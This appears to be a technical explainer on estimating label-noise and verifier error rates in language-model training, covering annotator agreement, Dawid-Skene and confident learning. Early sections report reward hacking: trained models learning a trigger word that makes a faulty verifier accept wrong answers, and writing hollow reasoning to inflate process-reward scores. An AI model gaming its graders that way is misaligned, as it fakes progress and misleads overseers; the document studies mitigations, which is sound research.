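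These figures come from measurements outside reinforcement learning, so they show what happens when a judge grades a stronger model's answers, but not what happens as a single model trains against that judge. Gupta and Joshi therefore treat a similar decline in verifiers that do have an answer key as a hypothesis.

They report more direct evidence for other kinds of reward. In one run, the model's own majority answer served as the answer key, and reward accuracy fell from about 80% to 48% within roughly 260 steps. In another experiment, a weak judge graded medical answers against a list of criteria. As training went on, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers didn't meet grew from 39% to 65%. This trend did not appear with a stronger judge.

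A verifier's accuracy on a fixed test set can therefore be out of date soon after training begins. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training, and tracking a trusted score alongside the training reward. In the run with the 4-billion-parameter judge, anyone watching only the reward would have concluded that the model was steadily improving.

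### Trusted checks, stronger verifiers and repaired tests

Egashira and colleagues tested whether occasional use of a perfect verifier could repair training with systematic false acceptances. When they used it on one step in ten, training that would otherwise have plateaued was only delayed. The same schedule only slowed the collapse caused by the programming word, but using the perfect verifier on every second step prevented it.

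In most cases the model kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work. The faulty verifier then accepted everything, so the model learned only from the steps that used the perfect verifier. This works only if a team can run a trusted check that often.

Adding a trusted reward at every training step doesn't guarantee stability either. *Stop Summation* (2025) describes training with a process reward model, which scores each step of an answer's reasoning. The model being trained learned to write reasoning steps that looked like thinking but never solved the problem. Adding a reward for correct final answers helped, but a run that kept this reward and doubled the weight of the reasoning scores collapsed at training step 365.

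Researchers have tried stronger verifiers mainly against the false rejections of rule-based checkers. Gupta and Joshi give these results:

| Change to the verifier | Error it was meant to reduce | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A small model reviews the checker's rejections | Natural false rejections | 2.6 to 2.8 points higher accuracy for 6% more time per step |
| A much more accurate model replaces the checker | Natural false rejections | 0.8 points higher accuracy |
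| The checker runs first, then a model | Natural false rejections | 2.3 points higher accuracy for 26% more training time |
| Extra training of a judge on known triggers | Exploitable false acceptances | Prevented all eight collapses seen with the original judge |

Better accuracy on a fixed test set brought only small gains in training. The study in the first row also didn't report how often the reviewing model accepted wrong answers. A new search found triggers that still made the retrained judge in the last row accept between 9% and 31% of wrong answers. A model trained for longer might find these triggers too.

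Corrections that use known error rates have not been tested on false acceptances that the model can learn to trigger. They would also need new rates whenever the model's behaviour changed.

Repairing tests works best when the errors are confined to particular problems. Zhang's larger set of tests removed the inflated reward, although it barely improved the model. A team may not need to repair every set, because replacing the 18 worst would have removed about half of the false acceptances. Zhang could find most of these sets before training by having the untrained model write 16 programs per problem and running both sets of tests on them. The share of passing programs that failed the larger set predicted where false acceptances would occur in training (rank correlation 0.80).

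This method requires a better set of tests for comparison, and writing one can introduce new errors. In an audit cited by Gupta and Joshi, 62% of the repair tests that language models wrote were defective and rejected the reference solution. If a test rejects every correct program, the model being trained can't learn to solve that problem.

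## How flip rates are estimated, and how the estimates mislead

Before a team can use a known flip rate, someone has to measure it. The most direct way is an audit, in which the team compares some of its labels with answers it trusts. If annotators get 80 of 400 such items wrong, the estimated flip rate is 20%, with a standard error of

√(0.2 × 0.8 / 400) = 0.02,

or 2 percentage points. The audit assumes that the trusted answers are right and that the audited items resemble the rest of the data. If the team chooses items with obvious answers, or if annotators recognise the test items and take more care over them, the estimate will be too low.

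Checking whether the rate is the same everywhere requires more items. If the team divides the 400 items evenly among ten classes, item types or periods, each group has 40, and the standard error for a group with a 20% rate is about 6 points. For the difference between two such groups, it is about 9 points. This audit could detect a rise from 5% to 35%, but it would often miss one from 15% to 25%. Reducing each group's standard error to 2 points would take 4,000 items. The team can manage with fewer by testing one division at a time, for example by splitting the same 400 items in half by class and then, separately, by date.

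The way the team draws the sample also matters. With the one-sided errors of the opening example, someone who audits the 700 recorded negatives will find that 200 (29%) are wrong. But ρ₁ is the share of true positives that annotators missed, which is 40%. To calculate ρ₁, the team must scale up the counts from both the recorded negatives and the recorded positives, then divide the 200 missed positives by all 500 true positives.

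### Agreement between two annotators

Trusted answers are expensive, so many teams collect two labels per item and infer the flip rate from how often they match. Suppose every item has one correct label out of two, and both annotators make mistakes independently at the same rate ρ. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = (1 − ρ)² + ρ² = 1 − 2ρ(1 − ρ).

If A is the agreement rate, solving for the flip rate gives

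ρ = (1 − √(2A − 1)) / 2.

Agreement of 68% is consistent with a flip rate of either 20% or 80%, so to conclude that the rate is 20%, the team must also assume that annotators are right more often than wrong.

When the assumptions hold and the flip rate is 20%, the method is about as precise as an audit of the same size. With 400 items, both have a standard error of about 2 points. At a 40% flip rate, the method's standard error rises to about 6 points, because agreement hardly changes as the flip rate approaches one half.

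When the assumptions fail, more data won't help. The table applies the formula to five situations with unlimited data.

| What happens | Agreement | Estimated flip rate | True average flip rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random flips at 20% | 68% | 20% | 20% |
| Annotators miss 40% of positives and raise no false alarms, with equal classes | 76% | 14% | 20% |
| Annotators guess on 40% of items and make no mistakes on the rest | 80% | 11% | 20% |
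| The same 20% of items mislead both annotators | 100% | 0% | 20% |
| Opinion divides 60–40 on every item, and nobody makes a mistake | 52% | 40% | 0% |

Uneven error rates always make the estimated flip rate too low. If two annotators err independently on each item with flip rate ρ(x), and A is the rate at which they agree, then 2A − 1 is the average of (1 − 2ρ(x))² over all items. An average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so taking the square root of 2A − 1 overstates how reliable the labels are. Shared errors are the extreme case, because each item's rate is then 0 or 1. Honest disagreement makes the estimate too high, so a dataset with both problems could produce a plausible estimate by accident.

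Bucarelli and colleagues extend the calculation to C equally common classes with symmetric noise:

ρ = (1 − 1/C)(1 − √κ).

Here κ is Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. It equals (A − chance) / (1 − chance), where "chance" is how often the annotators would agree if their labels were unrelated. With two equally common classes, chance is 50%, so an agreement A of 68% gives a κ of 0.36 and the same flip rate of 20%.

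A fuller method uses the whole table of matching and mismatched labels to estimate a transition matrix. It assumes that all annotators share one symmetric matrix and that the share of items in each class is known. The estimation error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many items.

Their data show that real annotators can violate these assumptions. They report a separate matrix for each of three people who judged the sentiment of 500 English tweets by members of parliament. One annotator correctly labelled 75% of the tweets in one class and 97% in another. For the Spanish tweets, one annotator's matrix differed from the other two about three times as much as those two differed from each other.

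### What a third annotator adds

Unless a team already knows how common each class is, it can't tell from two labels per item whether the errors are symmetric, because very different datasets can produce exactly the same pattern of labels from a pair of annotators.

| Result | Half the items positive, 40% of positives missed | 22% of items positive, symmetric flips at 14% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two annotators both choose "positive" | 18% | 18% |
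| They disagree | 24% | 24% |
| Both choose "negative" | 58% | 58% |
| Three annotators all choose "positive" | 11% | 14% |

A third independent label separates the two explanations. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, gave the standard method for using such labels. It estimates a transition matrix for each annotator together with the true labels:

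1. Guess each item's true label, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and calculate each annotator's matrix and the class shares.
3. Use the matrices to calculate the probability of each possible true label for every item.
4. Repeat the second and third steps with these probabilities until the estimates settle.

Suppose the classes are equally common, one annotator errs 10% of the time and two others each err 30%. If the first labels an item positive and the other two label it negative, the odds that it is positive are 9 × (3/7)², or about 1.65 to 1. The method therefore gives the minority label a probability of 62%. In the next round, the item counts as 62% of a positive and 38% of a negative.

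Bucarelli and colleagues note that the results depend on good starting values. The method also assumes that annotators err independently once the true label is given. If the same misleading feature leads two of three annotators to the wrong label, the method may rate the third as inaccurate. GLAD (Whitehill et al., 2009) adds a difficulty parameter for each item, which helps with items that are merely hard. Comparing annotators' labels cannot reveal an error that all of them share.

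Better estimates of annotators' error rates don't always improve the classifier much. When Bucarelli and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10N, accuracy was 70.5% with one of each image's three human labels picked at random, 73.6% with the majority vote, 73.9% with the Dawid–Skene labels and 74.1% with probabilities from their own estimated matrix.

*InstanT* (2023) includes a theorem that three informative labels are necessary and sufficient to identify a transition matrix that varies with the item's features. Labels are informative if the matrix has full rank, which for two classes means ρ₀ + ρ₁ ≠ 1. *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (2023) drops this condition, but its result on how many labels are needed is less optimistic.

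The theorem concerns the distribution of triples of labels. A team can estimate that distribution only from many items that share the same flip rates, so three votes on one photograph don't reveal its flip rate.

Labels for different tags on the same item can't replace repeated labels for one tag either. *Multi-Label Noise Transition Matrix Estimation with Label Correlations* (2023) covers items that can have several tags, such as a photograph of both a beach and a boat. It proves that the noisy labels for two tags aren't enough to identify the transition matrix for one of them.

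### Transition matrices from one label per item

Most datasets have only one label per item, so estimating flip rates also requires the items' features. An anchor point is an item that certainly belongs to a known class. If 45% of photographs that unmistakably show a lynx are labelled "cat" and 55% are labelled "lynx", those percentages form the lynx row of the transition matrix. A network trained on the noisy labels can estimate these percentages, provided that it hasn't memorised the labels and that labelling errors depend only on the true class.

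Without anchor points, many transition matrices fit the same noisy data. Suppose the noisy posteriors in a two-class dataset range from 0.2 to 0.8. Symmetric flips at 20% would produce this range if the clean posteriors range from 0 to 1. So would flips at 10% with clean posteriors from 0.125 to 0.875, or no flips with clean posteriors from 0.2 to 0.8.

*Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) describes this problem geometrically. With three classes, each item's noisy posterior is a point, and the rows of the matrix are the corners of a triangle that must contain all the points, but many triangles fit. Its method looks for the triangle that gives the "cleanest" clean posteriors, and the paper shows that the answer is unique if each class has near-certain examples. Volume minimisation, which the time-varying estimator TENOR also uses,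 picks the smallest triangle that fits.

Both approaches attribute as much of the uncertainty as possible to annotators' mistakes. This makes sense for photographs of common objects, because each class has some unmistakable examples. But in preference data, careful people may disagree about every pair. If annotators split 80–20 on the most one-sided pairs, the smallest matrix implies a 20% flip rate even if nobody made a mistake.

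Another approach assumes that similar items belong to the same true class. *Leveraging Inter-rater Agreement for Classification in the Presence of Noisy Labels*, by Bucarelli, Cassano and colleagues, describes how the method compares an item's label with those of its two nearest neighbours, which supplies the three labels needed to identify the flip rates. But neighbours are also likely to share whatever misleads annotators. If annotators label most cats with tufted ears as lynxes, a tufted cat's nearest neighbours will probably have the same wrong label.

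In *A Second-Order Approach to Learning with Instance-Dependent Label Noise*, Zhu, Liu and Liu (2020) estimate that if each item has its own matrix of flip rates, the number of unknowns is roughly the number of items times the square of the number of classes. For 50,000 images in ten classes, that is about five million unknowns to estimate from only 50,000 labels.

The next table summarises what each kind of data can identify when there are two classes.

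| Data | What it identifies | What the team must assume |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One noisy label per item | A range of possible flip rates | Anchor points, to narrow the range to one answer |
| Two labels per item | One symmetric rate and the class shares | Independent errors, one correct label, annotators mostly right |
| Three labels per item | Both flip rates for each annotator, and the class shares | Independent errors, one correct label, annotators better than chance |
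| Trusted labels for a random sample | Any average rate, including shared errors | The trusted labels are right |

### Confident learning

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2021), in *Confident Learning*, estimate the noise by counting items whose label differs from a model's confident prediction. They get the predictions for each item from a model that wasn't trained on it. They set a separate threshold for each class, equal to the average probability the model gives that class across the items labeled with it.

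Suppose this average is 0.6 for photographs labelled "lynx". A photograph labelled "cat" counts as a mislabelled lynx if the model gives "lynx" a probability of at least 0.6. If several classes pass their thresholds, the method picks the most likely one. These counts give an estimate of how often annotators assign each label to each true class.

The method assumes that noise depends only on the class, and it relies on the model's probabilities. It can also mistake honest disagreement for error. Suppose 60% of careful annotators choose A in every pair, and the model has learned this exactly. The thresholds are then 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. Every pair meets both thresholds, so the method takes A as the true label and counts all the B labels as mistakes. Like the agreement formula, it estimates 40% noise even though the annotators made no errors.

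Systematic errors can make the estimated flip rate too low. If annotators always prefer the longer response, a model can predict their choices almost perfectly, and few of the wrong labels will disagree with its predictions.

### Appeals to a second verifier

Because a verifier's error rates can change during training, Cai and colleagues keep updating their estimate of ρ₁. They send a random 10% of the rule-based checker's rejections to a small language model and divide the number it overturns by 0.1 to estimate the total number of false rejections. They then calculate

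ρ₁ = estimated false rejections / (estimated false rejections + accepted answers).

Suppose the model writes 1,024 answers, of which 500 are correct, and the checker accepts only 400 of the correct ones and rejects the other 624 answers. About a tenth of the rejections, or 62, go to appeal. If the language model reviewing the appeals correctly overturns ten, scaling up gives an estimate of 100 false rejections, so the estimate of ρ₁ is 100/500, or 20%. Cai and colleagues average this with earlier estimates, giving the newest one a weight of 10%. After a sudden change in the flip rate, the average takes about seven updates to move halfway to the new rate.

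The accuracy of the estimate depends on the accuracy of the second verifier. In a test on 500 answers to mathematics problems, Cai and colleagues found that a language-model verifier rejected 81 correct answers and accepted 168 wrong ones. Since at least 81 answers were correct, at most 419 were wrong, so the verifier accepted at least 40% of the wrong answers. In the example above, a second verifier that accepted 80% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones would overturn about 29 of the 62 appeals, giving an estimate of 42% for ρ₁, more than twice the true rate.

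In one of their training runs, the language model overturned the rejection in 27% of appeals, a smaller share than in this example, but that figure doesn't show how many of those answers were correct. A team could estimate that from trusted labels for a sample of appeals. It would also need to check some accepted answers to estimate ρ₀, which the appeals don't measure. Ignoring ρ₀ was reasonable in the 500-answer test because the rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers there.

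The same test shows why published error rates need a stated denominator. The rule-based checker wrongly rejected 52 of the 500 answers, which Cai and colleagues report as a marginal rate of 10.4%. But the language-model verifier wrongly accepted 168 answers, so at most 332 were correct. If both verifiers judged the same answers, the checker's ρ₁, the share of correct answers it rejected, was at least 52/332, or about 16%.

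### Reported error rates in preference data

*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) cites reports of more than 20% noise in many preference datasets, but notes that individual items have no ground-truth label. A reported rate therefore depends heavily on what the researchers used in place of the truth.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, estimated the flip rate with Cleanlab, a program based on confident learning. *RLTHF* (2025) describes training a reward model on all the human labels and counting how often it scored the response the annotator had not chosen higher than the one they had.

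| Dataset | Source of the labels | Reported rate | How the researchers obtained it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SHP | People | 47.8% | Labels that Cleanlab flagged |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% | Labels that Cleanlab flagged |
| HH-RLHF | People | 25% | Disagreement with a reward model trained on the labels |
| TL;DR | People | 20% | Disagreement with a reward model trained on the labels |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 6.1% | Labels that Cleanlab flagged |
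| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% | Labels that Cleanlab flagged |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language model | 1.4% | Labels that Cleanlab flagged |

The two figures for HH-RLHF differ by 14 points. Part of the difference may arise because Pan and colleagues model each response's label separately. Their 321,600 samples are twice the number of comparisons in the dataset's training set, which suggests that Cleanlab also evaluated responses one at a time. A mediocre response that beat a terrible one would then be labeled "preferred", and one that lost to an excellent response would be labeled "rejected". A model given only one response will get many such labels wrong even if annotators made no mistakes.

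The 25% figure can miss annotators' systematic errors, because a reward model trained on the labels can learn those errors and then won't disagree with them. It can also include honest minority choices, which the model may dispute. *RLTHF* reports that DPO worked better with the disputed labels reversed than with the original ones, and concludes that the reversals corrected more labels than they spoiled. This suggests that many of the labels were unhelpful for training, but it doesn't show that a quarter of them were mistakes.

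The low figures are also hard to interpret. A language model that applies the same bias to every response produces labels that are easy to predict, so the 6.1% for UltraFeedback may partly reflect consistency rather than accuracy.

In a simulated task, researchers can compare people's choices with the true reward. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that human choices contradicted the reward in 60% and 55% of comparisons on two tasks in which a robot hand manipulates a pen. If these figures were flip rates, reversing every label would improve the data. But people may have judged something the reward doesn't measure, such as how natural the movement looked.

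Comparing an annotator's answers with each other requires no ground truth. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compares the scores each annotator gave on pairs of similar prompts and counts a difference of at least 15 points as a conflict. The median annotator had conflicting scores on more than half of these pairs in the PRISM dataset and about a third in PluriHarms. Some conflicts may reflect real differences between the prompts, so the conflict rates are not flip rates.

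### Tests that expose a violation

A team with trusted labels can compare error rates by class, by difficulty and by date. It should judge difficulty without looking at the annotators' errors, for example by the blur in a photograph or the gap in quality between two responses. Otherwise it will define the hard items as those that annotators got wrong.

Repeated labels can reveal uneven error rates even without trusted answers. With four labels per item, the team can estimate the flip rate from how often pairs of annotators agree, then predict how often the four votes should split two to two. The table shows both calculations for the dataset in which annotators guess on 40% of items and make no mistakes on the rest.

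| Votes | Predicted by one flip rate of 11% | Actual share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4–0 | 62% | 65% |
| 3–1 | 32% | 20% |
| 2–2 | 6% | 15% |

Among 1,000 items, the team would find about 150 even splits where it expected 60. This rules out a single symmetric flip rate with one correct answer per item. It doesn't show whether the contested items are difficult or matters of opinion. Three labels per item wouldn't be enough for this test, since with two classes, how often pairs agree already determines how often all three agree.

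To test for drift, the team can mix trusted items into the work throughout the labelling period and check whether errors cluster. Suppose an annotator's flip rate is 5% in the first half of a shift and 35% in the second. After she gets one trusted item wrong, she gets the next one wrong about 31% of the time, compared with 17% after a correct answer. With a constant rate of 20% and independent errors, both figures would be 20%. A rise in errors can also mean that the instructions have changed and the trusted answers are out of date, so the team should check those answers before blaming the annotators.

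Public preference data often don't allow such tests. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), the data available for analysis typically contain the prompt, the candidate responses and the recorded choice. Researchers need dates to measure drift and annotator identifiers to separate one person's errors from another's.

The equivalent test for a verifier is to compare, across formats, lengths and common phrases, how often it rejects known correct answers and how often it accepts known wrong ones. Cai and colleagues show that the bias left after their correction depends on how strongly the verifier's errors are related to the features that training changes.
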